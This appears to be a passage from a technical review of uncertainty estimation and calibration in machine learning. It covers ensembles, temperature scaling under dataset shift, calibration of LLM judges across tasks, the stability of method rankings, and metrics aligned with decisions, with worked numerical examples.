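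On all ten benchmarks, pairs of models with less similar answers by this measure shared fewer wrong answers, after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22. Differences in meaning alone did not clearly predict fewer shared wrong answers.

Tieman and Markou let groups of five models vote, and counted an answer only if at least three models gave it. Groups chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. They also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 against 71.6.

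Agreement can also be weak evidence that an answer is correct. The diverse groups reached a majority on about 84% of questions, and roughly one in seven of those majority answers was wrong. Someone who treated a majority as confirmation would therefore accept many errors.

### Where disagreement helps

Disagreement among ensemble members is more informative than agreement. If one member gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 and another gives "dog" 0.98 for the same input, at least one of them is badly wrong, so the ensemble's confidence should be lower. When members agree, they may all be right or may all have learned the same mistake.

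Ovadia and colleagues found a case in which disagreement clearly helped distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. They trained text classifiers on posts from ten online discussion groups and tested them on posts from ten others. Of the methods they compared, only ensembles consistently had higher entropy on the unfamiliar posts than on familiar ones. The ensemble members were separately trained copies of the baseline network, so their average entropy should have been close to that network's. The split of entropy described earlier then implies that any entropy the ensemble had beyond that average came from disagreement.

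Ensembles also did best when Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and then mixed in sequences from 60 unknown classes. But even with ensembles, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

A system can also use disagreement to decide when to decline to answer, although a stricter rule isn't always better. When Tieman and Markou required four of the five models to agree, the groups chosen for diversity answered fewer questions than the comparison groups and were no more accurate on those they answered.

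Chavare recommends treating an ensemble's band as a lower bound on the uncertainty in problems like the crash simulations, and measuring the band's coverage on simulations the networks have not seen. A hospital that lets an ensemble decide cases without a doctor whenever the members agree could run a similar check on labelled cases from its own patients. These would need to include some cases on which the members agreed, because reviewing only the disagreements would miss mistakes that all the members make.

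## Whether in-domain results hold on shifted data

A hospital that tests an ensemble on its own labelled cases learns how the ensemble behaves on its patients. Most users, however, have only the published in-domain scores, and their own data may come from a different scanner, season or group of patients. Those scores help them choose a model only if the models that do well in domain also do well on shifted data.

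### Identical scores from different models

If $P$ is the training distribution and $s$ scores a single prediction, the expected in-domain score of model $f$ is

$$S_P(f)=\mathbb E_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\,s(f(X),Y)\,]$$

Suppose another model $g$ gives the same probabilities as $f$ on every input that $P$ can produce, and different ones on all other inputs. Then $S_P(f)=S_P(g)$. The two models will also match on ECE, AUROC and every other measure computed from in-domain predictions.

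Two networks trained on daytime photographs of animals could make identical predictions on every daytime photograph. On photographs taken at night, both might misidentify half the animals, one with a confidence of 0.95 and the other with a confidence of 0.5. Testing them on more daytime photographs would not reveal this difference.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good held-out performance. If the procedure responds only to in-domain performance, which of these models it produces is arbitrary. They trained sets of models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only details such as the random seed. In every application, models with equal in-domain performance performed differently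 on tests designed to resemble conditions of use.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where doing well in domain conflicts with doing well in use. In one, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so using them improved the in-domain score. But a network used to help diagnose lesions would see them before anyone had marked them.

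*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) also found large differences between models with nearly equal in-domain scores. It tested models that predict whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital. On one dataset, an ordinary ensemble predicted deaths with an AUROC of 0.847, and an anchored ensemble, which ties each member to its own random starting point, had an AUROC of 0.832. Ulmer and colleagues then multiplied one randomly chosen input variable by up to 10,000, as a data-entry fault might. Most models, including the ordinary ensemble, became more confident on the corrupted records, but the anchored ensemble did not.

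Extreme inputs can make a model extremely confident. In a logistic regression, a variable with a value of 1 and a weight of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the log-odds. If a fault changes the value to 1,000, the variable adds 500, and the predicted probability becomes almost exactly 1.

### When in-domain data contain enough information

Under some conditions, in-domain data do determine how a model will score elsewhere. Afrin and Shihab state the standard result. Let $Q$ be the distribution of data in use. If every kind of input in $Q$ also occurs in $P$, and the chance of each label given the input is the same in both, then

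$$\mathbb E_Q\,[\,s(f(X),Y)\,]=\mathbb E_P\,[\,w(X)\,s(f(X),Y)\,]$$

The weight $w(x)$ is how many times more common input $x$ is in $Q$ than in $P$.

Suppose 80% of the test photographs were taken by day and 20% at night, and that lower scores are better. Model $f$ scores 0.10 by day and 0.60 at night, and model $g$ scores 0.20 and 0.30. Overall, $f$ scores 0.20 and $g$ scores 0.22, so $f$ ranks first. If half the photographs in use are taken at night, each daytime test photograph gets a weight of 0.625 and each night one a weight of 2.5, and the expected scores become 0.35 for $f$ and 0.25 for $g$. The ranking reverses even though the test set included both kinds of photograph. Separate scores for day and night would have shown the user that $f$ does worse than $g$ at night.

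Reweighting the test data can't account for night photographs if the data contain none. Collecting unlabelled photographs from the new setting doesn't solve the problem either, as Afrin and Shihab show with a short proof. If two settings have identical inputs, but a model is right 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other, any correction method without labels must output the same confidence in both. That confidence will be wrong by at least 25 points in one of them.

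### The case for trusting in-domain results

Two networks that behave alike in domain may usually behave alike on shifted data too, because trained networks have similar designs, learn from the same examples and tend to use similar features. The argument from identical scores shows only that exceptions are possible.

Evidence on accuracy supports the objection. Abe and colleagues compared the error rates of 367 single networks and ensembles on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2, which other researchers had collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. In-domain error explained 99.5% of the variance in error on the new images. Earlier studies had found similar trends for other pairs of datasets.

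ImageNetV2 is a mild shift, however. When Abe and colleagues tested severely corrupted images, single networks could depart from the trend. Such a trend also has to be checked separately for each measure, because a model's confidence may not follow a trend that its accuracy follows.

### Why a fitted temperature may not transfer

Let $c$ and $a$ be a model's average confidence and accuracy in domain, and $c'$ and $a'$ the same quantities on shifted data. The gap on the shifted data is

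$$c'-a'=(c-a)+(a-a')-(c-c')$$

A model's overconfidence on shifted data (its average confidence minus its accuracy) equals its overconfidence on in-domain data, plus the fall in accuracy, minus the fall in confidence. Fitting a temperature on in-domain data brings the in-domain overconfidence close to zero, but the fit uses no information about how far accuracy and confidence will fall on shifted data.

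If a model's accuracy falls from 90% in domain to 60% on shifted data, while its average confidence falls only from 90% to 85%, its confidence on the shifted data exceeds its accuracy by 25 points on average. Expected calibration error (ECE) can't be smaller than this gap, so it is at least 25 points on the shifted data, although it may have been close to zero in domain.

A different temperature could fix this, but it would make in-domain calibration worse. With two classes and the same confidence on every input, lowering confidence from 0.85 to 0.60 requires a further temperature of about 4.3. That temperature would reduce in-domain confidence from 0.90 to 0.63, making the model underconfident by 27 points. An engineer needs labels from both settings to find the right temperature for each.

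### A benchmark with 80 image corruptions

Ovadia and colleagues measured how much this problem affects different methods. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then tested both on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. The table summarizes each method's ECE over the resulting 80 test sets, in percentage points. Half of the test sets gave an ECE between the lower and upper quartiles.

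| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Single network with a fitted temperature | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

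On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than the ensemble at the lower quartile but a much higher one at the upper quartile. Ovadia and colleagues found that its ECE was low under weak distortions and rose steeply as they became stronger, though it still did better than no correction. Someone who compared the two methods only on nearly clean images could reasonably have preferred temperature scaling, which also needs a tenth of the computation.

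Ensembles did best overall on both datasets and had the lowest median Brier scores. On ImageNet, dropout had a better median ECE than temperature scaling but a worse median Brier score, at 0.754 against 0.726. Dropout's Brier score was even slightly worse than the uncorrected network's 0.733.

The results for handwritten digits were quite different. Ovadia and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST and tested it on digits they had rotated or moved sideways. Variational inference had the worst accuracy on the ordinary test set but the best Brier score, by a wide margin, on strongly altered digits. It was generally the least confident method, which helped when every method was making many mistakes.

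This reversal shows that the most robust method can rank last on in-domain accuracy. But it would also have been a mistake to choose variational inference for its results on MNIST digits, because it proved hard to train on larger problems and did far worse than every other method on a dataset of online advertisements. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that the order of methods is mostly consistent across their datasets, with MNIST as the exception.

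Temperature scaling also failed most clearly on the advertising data, where the task was to predict clicks. Ovadia and colleagues simulated change over time by replacing some of each advertisement's categories with random ones. Scaling made the predictions slightly worse, raising the median Brier score from 0.385 to 0.391 and the median NLL from 0.788 to 0.829.

### Whether ensembles are unusually robust

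The ensembles' lead under distortion could arise because averaging protects specifically against shift, or because ensembles are simply better models whose in-domain lead carries over. Effective robustness distinguishes between these explanations. It is a model's performance on shifted data minus the performance expected from its in-domain result, based on a trend fitted to single networks.

Suppose single networks with 76% accuracy in domain usually get 63% on shifted data, and those with 80% usually get 68%. If averaging several of the 76% networks gives an ensemble that gets 80% in domain and 68% on shifted data, the ensemble gains five points on shifted data but has no effective robustness, because a single network with 80% in-domain accuracy would usually do as well.

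Abe and colleagues found that, on several pairs of datasets, ensembles followed the same trend between in-domain and shifted results as single networks for error rate, NLL and Brier score. Ensembles of networks with different designs also followed it, as did substitutes that need less computation, such as Monte Carlo dropout and MIMO. In the comparison of ImageNet with ImageNetV2, in-domain NLL explained 98.9% of the variance in shifted NLL, and the figure was the same for the Brier score.

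This supports in-domain evaluation, because it implies that someone who picks an ensemble for its better in-domain log-likelihood will usually also get a better log-likelihood under a similar shift, just as they would with a better single network. It also fits their earlier finding that a larger network can improve predictions for much the same images as an ensemble does.

Even with a figure of 98.9%, in-domain NLL can misrank close rivals on shifted data. The models ranged widely in quality, which makes a strong trend easy to obtain. If the deviations from the trend follow a bell curve, two models whose in-domain NLLs differ by a tenth of a standard deviation will swap places on the shifted data about a quarter of the time. Papers often compare methods this close.

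Abe and colleagues found no clear trend, however, between in-domain and shifted expected calibration error (ECE). A variant of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them followed a trend from CIFAR-10 to one shifted dataset. On ImageNet, though, its in-domain values explained only 11% of the variance in its shifted values. The ImageNet models fell into two groups depending on their design, one with low calibration error on the shifted images and one with high error.

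### Why the choice of metric decides the answer

In-domain results thus predict shifted results well for the Brier score and poorly for ECE. The formula for the gap on shifted data suggests why. In-domain gaps are often only a few points, while accuracy and confidence can each fall by tens of points under shift. The shifted gap then depends mainly on whether the two fall together, which an in-domain test doesn't measure. (Noise in estimating small ECEs weakens the relationship further.)

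The Brier score also depends on accuracy and resolution, which carry over to shifted data more reliably. The next table shows two invented models that give the same confidence to every input. The Brier score here is the squared difference between confidence and correctness.

| | Model P, in domain | Model Q, in domain | Model P, shifted | Model Q, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 85% | 70% | 62% |
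| Confidence | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| ECE in points | 1 | 5 | 15 | 7 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.130 | 0.233 | 0.241 |

P has the better Brier score on both kinds of data, because it is right more often. Its ECE is better in domain but worse under shift, because its confidence falls by only six points while its accuracy falls by twenty. The in-domain ranking therefore holds under shift when measured by Brier score but reverses when measured by ECE, so papers that use different metrics could report opposite results, each correct for its metric.

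P is the better choice for someone who wants the better predictions overall. But if a machine acts on its own whenever confidence exceeds 0.8, P is more dangerous under shift, because the machine would act on every prediction from P and be wrong in 30% of cases, whereas it would never act on a prediction from Q.

### Changes of scanner, hospital and country

Artificial distortions may not resemble the changes models encounter in use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore used natural shifts. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms from different scanners, tissue samples with different stains, and wildlife photographs from different places.

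Five of the eight tasks showed a trade-off between in-domain and shifted calibration, most clearly in ECE. Adding unrelated images, photographs of textures, to the data used for fitting the temperature improved the calibration of single models on shifted data in every task, including the medical ones, but sometimes raised the in-domain ECE substantially. About one texture image for every ten ordinary ones worked well. A developer who compared fitting with and without the textures only on in-domain data could therefore have rejected the version that worked better after a change of scanner.

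The trade-off makes sense if models tend to become overconfident under shift. If a correction leaves a model slightly underconfident in domain, its accuracy can fall somewhat on shifted data before it becomes overconfident. Fitting the correction on data that includes images from none of the model's classes probably has this effect, because such images push the fit towards lower confidence.

The same reasoning may explain the results for ensembles. Rahaman and Thiery advised fitting the temperature after averaging, because an average of calibrated networks is usually underconfident. Roschewitz and colleagues confirmed that scaling after averaging gave the better in-domain ECE in five of the eight tasks. But scaling each member before averaging consistently gave the lower ECE on shifted data, where the resulting underconfidence seems to help.

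Making a model more underconfident doesn't always improve its calibration. When Roschewitz and colleagues added texture images while calibrating ensembles, ECE often got worse, both in domain and under shift. Averaging the ensemble members' predictions had perhaps already lowered confidence enough.

Some training methods can have an effect similar to that of a cautious correction. Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one, and entropy regularization penalizes very confident predictions. Among models that were not corrected after training, those trained with both methods had the lowest ECE on shifted data in seven of the eight tasks, though they often did somewhat worse in domain.

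Using an ensemble improved calibration on both in-domain and shifted data. So did fine-tuning a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of data, instead of training a new network from scratch. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute the gain from fine-tuning to the earlier training, not the network's size, based on a further experiment with models of different sizes.

### Vision models that start out underconfident

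The recent ImageNet models that Hekler and colleagues had found underconfident in domain had, unusually, a lower ECE on more distorted images, even though they made more mistakes on them. On ImageNetV2, the three recent models' ECE was 2.2 to 3.7 points lower than on ordinary ImageNet images. Three older models, which were overconfident in domain, had an ECE 1.6 to 5.1 points higher.

Shift made every model more confident relative to its accuracy, which increased overconfidence in the older models and cancelled underconfidence in the newer ones. The newer models also changed less. Ranking the models by in-domain ECE without correction would have favoured the Vision Transformer over ConvNeXt, but Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt for its robustness.

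Correcting underconfidence in domain can remove this protection. Suppose a model is 86% accurate and 77% confident in domain, and both figures fall to 70% under shift. Without correction, the model happens to be calibrated on the shifted data. If there are two classes and confidence is the same on every input within each dataset, the temperature that raises confidence from 77% to 86% in domain also raises it from 70% to 78% under shift, which makes the model overconfident by eight points.

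Hekler and colleagues found that a temperature fitted in domain raised the ECE of a recent model called EVA by 1.8 points at the second-highest level of distortion and by 3.4 at the highest. Three other, more flexible corrections also left EVA worse calibrated at those levels than no correction. Correction worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNetV2. ConvNeXt still benefited from correction there, but not on ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs chosen because an older network had misclassified them.

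Correction is still worth considering despite these results. Corrected recent models had lower ECEs than corrected older ones even under severe shift, and correction greatly improved the in-domain calibration of most of the recent models. A developer who expects severe shift should test the corrected and uncorrected versions on similarly shifted data.

The advantage of starting out underconfident did not extend to medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned models on photographs of skin lesions, and every design they tested, including ConvNeXt, had a higher ECE when distortion caused more errors. They conclude that the unusual behaviour on ImageNet came from extensive training on similar pictures, not from the designs themselves. So a model's behaviour under shift on one task may not predict its behaviour under shift on another. Roschewitz and colleagues, however, found that foundation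 models help with medical images. Both results can hold, because a fine-tuned model can get worse under shift and still do better than one trained from scratch.

### Satellite images under cloud and noise

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an in-domain ranking holds on shifted data. They trained the same simple classifier on features from each of 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. Some encoders were trained on satellite or aerial images, most of the others on everyday photographs, and one used random filters. They tested the classifiers on four collections of satellite and aerial images, to which they added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels.

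Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$. Between the encoders' rankings on clean images and at the middle level of cloud, $\tau$ was 0.39 for accuracy and 0.07 for ECE. About 70% of pairs of encoders kept their order by accuracy, but only about 54% did by ECE, close to the 50% expected by chance. Each figure is imprecise because there were only 16 encoders, but agreement declined as the images got worse under all three kinds of corruption.

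Accuracy rankings also did not hold under sensor noise, with a $\tau$ of 0.05 at the middle noise level. This seems to contradict the strong trends Abe and colleagues found, but the shift here was far more severe. Average accuracy fell from 84% to 15%, so few real differences remained to rank.

The encoder with random filters is the clearest example of an in-domain score that did not predict calibration on shifted data. On clean images, its classifier had an average accuracy of 74%, well below the others, but its ECE of 3.9 points was about the same as theirs. Under the heaviest cloud, it had the worst ECE of all.

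Lehmann and colleagues did, however, find a $\tau$ of 0.72 between the ECE rankings at the middle and highest levels of cloud, so rankings under moderate cloud are a good guide to rankings under heavy cloud. They are a weaker guide to rankings under other kinds of shift. The best-calibrated encoder under cloud ranked only in the middle under motion blur.

None of the usual remedies restored calibration. A temperature fitted on clean images left the ECE of the satellite-trained encoders almost unchanged under the middle level of cloud, at 40.3 points instead of 40.0. Ensembles of five classifiers helped somewhat at that level, but they increased one encoder's ECE by 2.7 points under the heaviest cloud. All the members received the same features, which may have limited the benefit. Replacing the classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean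 images, from about 3.6 to 10.8 points. The Gaussian process would therefore have ranked below the simple classifier in a comparison on clean images.

On clean images, the classifiers were more accurate when they declined to answer on the 10% of images where they were least confident. As corruption increased, this gain shrank to almost nothing because confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

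Lehmann and colleagues suggest a reason confidence stays too high. Under corruption, the features of satellite-trained encoders changed less than those of the other trained encoders but lost just as much useful information. If the features hardly change, neither does the classifier's confidence. The evidence is a correlation, and one encoder, Panopticon, is an exception. Its features changed little, but it made the fewest confident errors of this kind.

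### Language models that grade answers

Language models that act as judges estimate the probability that another model's answer is correct, and a shift from one task to another is a common problem for them. Afrin and Shihab tested whether a correction to a judge's stated confidence still works on a new task. They used 13 judges and eight tasks, including mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. For each judge, they fitted corrections on one task and applied them to another, which gave 1,176 transfers, counting a repetition with answers from a second model.

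The study compared temperature scaling with Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of the stated confidence by one fitted number and adds another. The table gives results for the 448 transfers in the main experiment. The uncorrected judges had an average Brier score of 0.414, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst.

| Correction | Labels from the new task | Change in Brier score | Transfers that got worse |
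|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling from another task | none | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature from another task | none | −0.147 | 13% |
| One temperature from all seven other tasks | none | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling from the new task | 16 | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature from the new task | 16 | −0.171 | 9% |

A temperature borrowed from another task usually helped, which looks better than the results for images. But the judges still scored worse on average than if they had always stated a confidence of 0.5, which would give a Brier score of 0.25. They averaged about 0.267 with the borrowed temperature and did much worse without correction. Much of the improvement probably came from pulling extreme confidences towards 0.5, which would help on almost any task. Platt scaling can also shift all the confidences up or down to match how often answers are right on the first task, which can do harm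 when that share differs on the new task.

Temperature scaling with sixteen labels from the new task brought the average to about 0.243, slightly better than always stating 0.5. The uncertainty is large because each task had only 40 questions. For example, the confidence intervals for the 9% and 13% rates of harm overlap widely.

Afrin and Shihab also tried to correct for the shift by reweighting the original task's examples, which the formula for in-domain data allows when the tasks' inputs overlap. But another classifier could almost always separate the two tasks' questions perfectly, so there was no useful overlap. Platt scaling gave the same average Brier score with these weights as without them.

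A correction fitted on another task did more harm when the judge was better to begin with. Four stronger judges had an average Brier score of 0.299 without correction. Platt scaling from another task worsened that score by 0.018 on average and did harm in 55% of transfers, while Platt scaling fitted to 16 labels from the new task improved it by 0.118. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which started at 0.232, scaling from another task worsened the score by 0.052 and scaling fitted to the new task improved it by 0.052. That is only one model, but a correction that doesn't fit can do more damage when a judge's confidence estimates are already good.

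A developer may not be able to spot a bad transfer by comparing how often answers are right on the two tasks. Afrin and Shihab found that this difference correlated only weakly (0.25) with the change in Brier score after Platt scaling, and the confidence interval included zero. The correlation fell to 0.09 with answers from the second model. Their proof shows why the comparison can mislead. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a probability of 0.25 and the other half 0.75, and both probabilities match how often those answers are right on the first task. On the second task, the answers rated 0.25 are right 75% of the time and those rated 0.75 are right 25% of the time. Half the answers are right on each task, so the difference is zero, but every probability on the second task is off by 50 percentage points.

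They also derived a stricter test that can prove a transferred correction has failed. In simulations, it detected only 13% of the failures even with 1,024 labels from each task. For most teams, a few labels from the new task are better used to fit a new temperature.

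## Whether a better score is a stable difference and a useful one

Afrin and Shihab had only 40 questions per task, so some of the differences they measured may have come from the choice of questions. Most comparisons of methods carry a similar risk. A paper usually reports results from one training set and a few random starts, and a different training set or different starts might have put another method first. Even if a method still scores better when the experiment is repeated, the difference helps a user only if it improves their decisions.

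### Repeating a comparison on new training sets

Zhan and colleagues tested how much a ranking depends on the training data. They compared six methods that predict a number and its uncertainty: a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, SWAG, variational inference and conformal prediction. Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on held-out data to set ranges that should contain the outcome at a chosen rate. They used one artificial dataset and four real ones, which covered subjects such as the energy needs of buildings and the strength of concrete. At each training size from 30 to 500 examples, they drew 50 random training sets from the same pool, trained every method from scratch on each set, and scored the trained models on a fixed test set.

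Their main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to numerical outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(P,y)=\int\bigl(P(z)-\mathbb 1[y\le z]\bigr)^2\,dz$$

Here $P(z)$ is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most $z$, and $y$ is the actual outcome. The score adds up the squared errors of these probabilities over all values of $z$, so lower is better.

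On the artificial data with 50 training examples, dropout had an average CRPS of 0.192 and ensembles 0.206. But the scores varied across training sets with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.017, slightly more than the gap between the methods.

### Two questions about a lead

Zhan and colleagues treat the score of method $m$ on training set $i$ as a sum of three parts:

$$y_{m,i}=\mu_m+\gamma_i+\varepsilon_{m,i},\qquad \varepsilon_{m,i}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_m^2)$$

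The method's long-run average is $\mu_m$, and $\gamma_i$ is the effect of a lucky or unlucky training set on all methods alike. The remaining variation, $\varepsilon_{m,i}$, can be larger for some methods than for others. Fitting this model with Bayesian inference produces thousands of plausible sets of averages, and the posterior probability of superiority is the share of these sets in which method A has the better average. Zhan and colleagues count a value above 0.95 as strong support for A, while a value near 0.5 leaves the comparison undecided.

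The minimum detectable difference concerns a single new comparison. It is the smallest true gap that such a comparison would show in the right direction at least 80% of the time:

$$\mathrm{MDD}=0.84\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_A-\mu_B)+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$$

The first term under the root measures the remaining uncertainty about the two averages, and the others measure how much each method's score varies between training sets. The factor 0.84 is the 80th percentile of a standard normal distribution.

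With 50 artificial training examples, the posterior probability that dropout beats ensembles was 1.000, yet the minimum detectable difference (0.021) was larger than the actual gap (0.015). Both results can hold because 50 repetitions are enough to show which method is better on average, but a single comparison is still noisy. A team that trained each method on one new set of 50 examples would see dropout ahead only 72% of the time. Reaching 80% took at least 200 training examples.

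### Rankings that reverse as data grow

The table gives the posterior probability that dropout has a better average CRPS than a deep ensemble. Values near 0 mean that the ensemble is better. Some datasets were too small for the largest training sizes.

| Training examples | Artificial | Energy | Concrete | Robot arm | Yacht hulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
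| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.00 | – |
| 500 | 1.00 | – | 0.95 | 1.00 | – |

On the energy data, dropout was almost certainly better than the ensemble with 50 examples and almost certainly worse with 200 (the probabilities that it was better were 1.000 and 0.019). A researcher who tested only one of these sizes would have good evidence for a conclusion that fails at the other. The gap at 200 examples was also small, with average scores of 0.095 for dropout and 0.090 for the ensemble. If the two scores vary independently, and by as much as they did here, the ensemble would score better in only about 63% of single comparisons.

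On the concrete data, the comparison was still undecided with 500 examples, where the unrounded probability was 0.945. The true uncertainty is probably larger than this suggests, because the pool held only 721 examples. Two training sets of 500 shared about 69% of their examples on average, so their scores probably varied less than they would have with entirely new data.

Larger differences were much more stable. On all four real datasets, dropout and variational inference beat the single network with probability above 0.95 at every training size. Ensembles did too, with one exception on the robot arm data.

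That exception suggests a problem with how the ensembles were trained. Their average CRPS on the robot arm data worsened from 0.466 with 100 examples to 0.537 with 500, although more data should normally help. On the artificial data, the ensembles' 90% ranges contained the outcome only 56–60% of the time. Better training settings, or a correction to the width of the ranges, might have changed some of the rankings in the table.

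The negative log-likelihood (NLL) varied much more between training sets than CRPS did, partly because a few severely overconfident predictions can dominate the NLL.

### What small datasets imply for large benchmarks

These results don't show that rankings on large image benchmarks are noise. On the artificial data, training on ten times as many examples reduced the standard deviation of CRPS by a factor of roughly 1.8 to 2.6, depending on the method. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, far more than any training set Zhan and colleagues used, and they didn't test classification or large networks. Ashukha and colleagues found that using five networks instead of one lowered calibrated NLL on ImageNet from 0.935 to 0.823, and a gap that wide is unlikely to come from chance.

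Small gaps between scores are less reliable, even with a large test set. Suppose the difference between two models' log-likelihoods has a standard deviation of 0.5 across images. With 10,000 test images, the average difference has a standard error of 0.005, so a lead of 0.01 is only just distinguishable from zero. With 100 images, the standard error is 0.05, and the same lead can't be distinguished from zero.

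A ranking of methods on one dataset may also not hold on another, however large the first dataset is. Dropout almost certainly beat ensembles on the robot arm data and almost certainly lost to them on the yacht hull data, and more robot arm data would not have revealed the loss. A hospital with 200 labelled scans therefore can't assume that the ranking from ImageNet applies to its scans.

In the related field of anomaly detection, where algorithms look for unusual examples, the number of datasets was a major source of instability in rankings. *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (Klüttermann et al., 2026) compared seven algorithms on collections of 25 to 400 datasets. Average ranks ran from 3.37 for the best algorithm to 4.88 for the worst. Neighbours in the ranking were therefore about 0.25 ranks apart on average, which is less than the typical uncertainty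 in a rank, 0.34. Algorithm settings and the number of datasets contributed much more to this uncertainty than random seeds did, so repeating an experiment with new seeds would miss most of it.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) re-examined an influential comparison of the extent to which vision models make errors on the same images. It found that many of the reported differences were not statistically reliable.

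### Metrics as averages over decisions

A stable lead in score can still be useless or harmful to someone who has to act on the predictions. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a disease. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of $c$, and leaving a sick one untreated incurs a loss of $1-c$. If the patient's risk is $p$, treatment has an expected loss of $(1-p)c$ and no treatment one of $p(1-c)$. Treatment is therefore better whenever $p$ exceeds $c$, which makes $c$ the threshold for treatment as well as a loss.

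Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, use such decisions to judge metrics. They call a metric decision-aligned if it ranks models exactly as their expected utility would, under some weighting of the possible decision problems. Formally, a metric $M$ for which lower is better must satisfy

$$h_y\bigl(M(f,y)\bigr)=\int -U_\theta(f,y)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

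Here $f$ stands for the predictions, $y$ for the true labels, $U_\theta$ for the utility of acting on the predictions in decision problem $\theta$, and $\pi$ for the weighting. Because only the order of the models matters, $h_y$ can be any strictly increasing function. The weighting $\pi$ must be the same for every set of labels.

The NLL meets this condition for two-class decisions, with the weighting $1/(c(1-c))$ described in the first section. If a sick patient has a predicted risk of $f$, every doctor with a threshold above $f$ withholds treatment, at a cost of $1-c$. Adding up these costs with that weighting gives

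$$\int_f^1\frac{1-c}{c(1-c)}\,dc=-\log f$$

which is the patient's contribution to the NLL. The Brier score, with its equal weights, meets the condition too. So does accuracy, which puts all the weight on $c=0.5$, where missing a sick patient costs the same as treating a healthy one.

Schneider and colleagues call all three weightings pathological. The criticism is convincing for accuracy, because the two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful in medical decisions. It is also a fair criticism of the NLL, which puts the most weight near thresholds of 0 and 1, where one kind of error does almost no harm compared with the other and the right action hardly depends on the prediction. It is less convincing for the Brier score, which weights all thresholds equally, a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know how harmful each kind of error is.

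### Why calibration error has no such weighting

For two-class decisions, expected calibration error (ECE) compares predicted risks with the share of patients who have the disease. Suppose a bin from 0.4 to 0.6 contains two patients, one sick and one healthy, so the share is 0.5. The sick patient's predicted risk then rises from 0.48 to 0.52.

- If the healthy patient's predicted risk is 0.52, the average prediction rises from 0.50 to 0.52, and the error rises from 0 to 0.02.
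- If the healthy patient's predicted risk is 0.48, the average rises from 0.48 to 0.50, and the error falls from 0.02 to 0.

The same change to one patient's prediction worsens ECE in one case and improves it in the other. The total loss from treatment decisions can't behave like this because it is a sum over patients, so changing one prediction has the same effect whatever the model predicts for anyone else. So no weighting of thresholds can reproduce the ranking by ECE. Schneider and colleagues prove this in general and show that AUROC for error detection fails for the same reason. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) notes that the result affects how any calibration diagnostic should be read.

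Calibration still matters for decisions, because a doctor who compares a predicted risk with a threshold relies on that risk being accurate. The proof shows only that a lower ECE doesn't guarantee better decisions, even on average over many kinds.

### A better score and a worse treatment decision

Suppose patients of a certain kind have a true risk of 0.15, and treatment is worthwhile above a threshold of 0.10. Model A predicts a risk of 0.09 for all of them, and model B predicts 0.30.

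| | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 0.09 | 0.30 | |
| NLL | 0.441 | 0.484 | A |
| Brier score (one class) | 0.131 | 0.150 | A |
| Gap between predicted and true risk | 0.06 | 0.15 | A |
| Decision at a threshold of 0.10 | no treatment | treatment | |
| Expected cost per patient | 0.135 | 0.085 | B |

Model A's prediction is closer to the true risk of 0.15 and scores better on every measure, but its small error puts it below the treatment threshold. Its patients go untreated, at an expected loss of 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.135. Model B overestimates the risk but leads to the right treatment, at an expected loss of 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.085. Predicting the exact risk would lead to the same treatment and the same loss as B.

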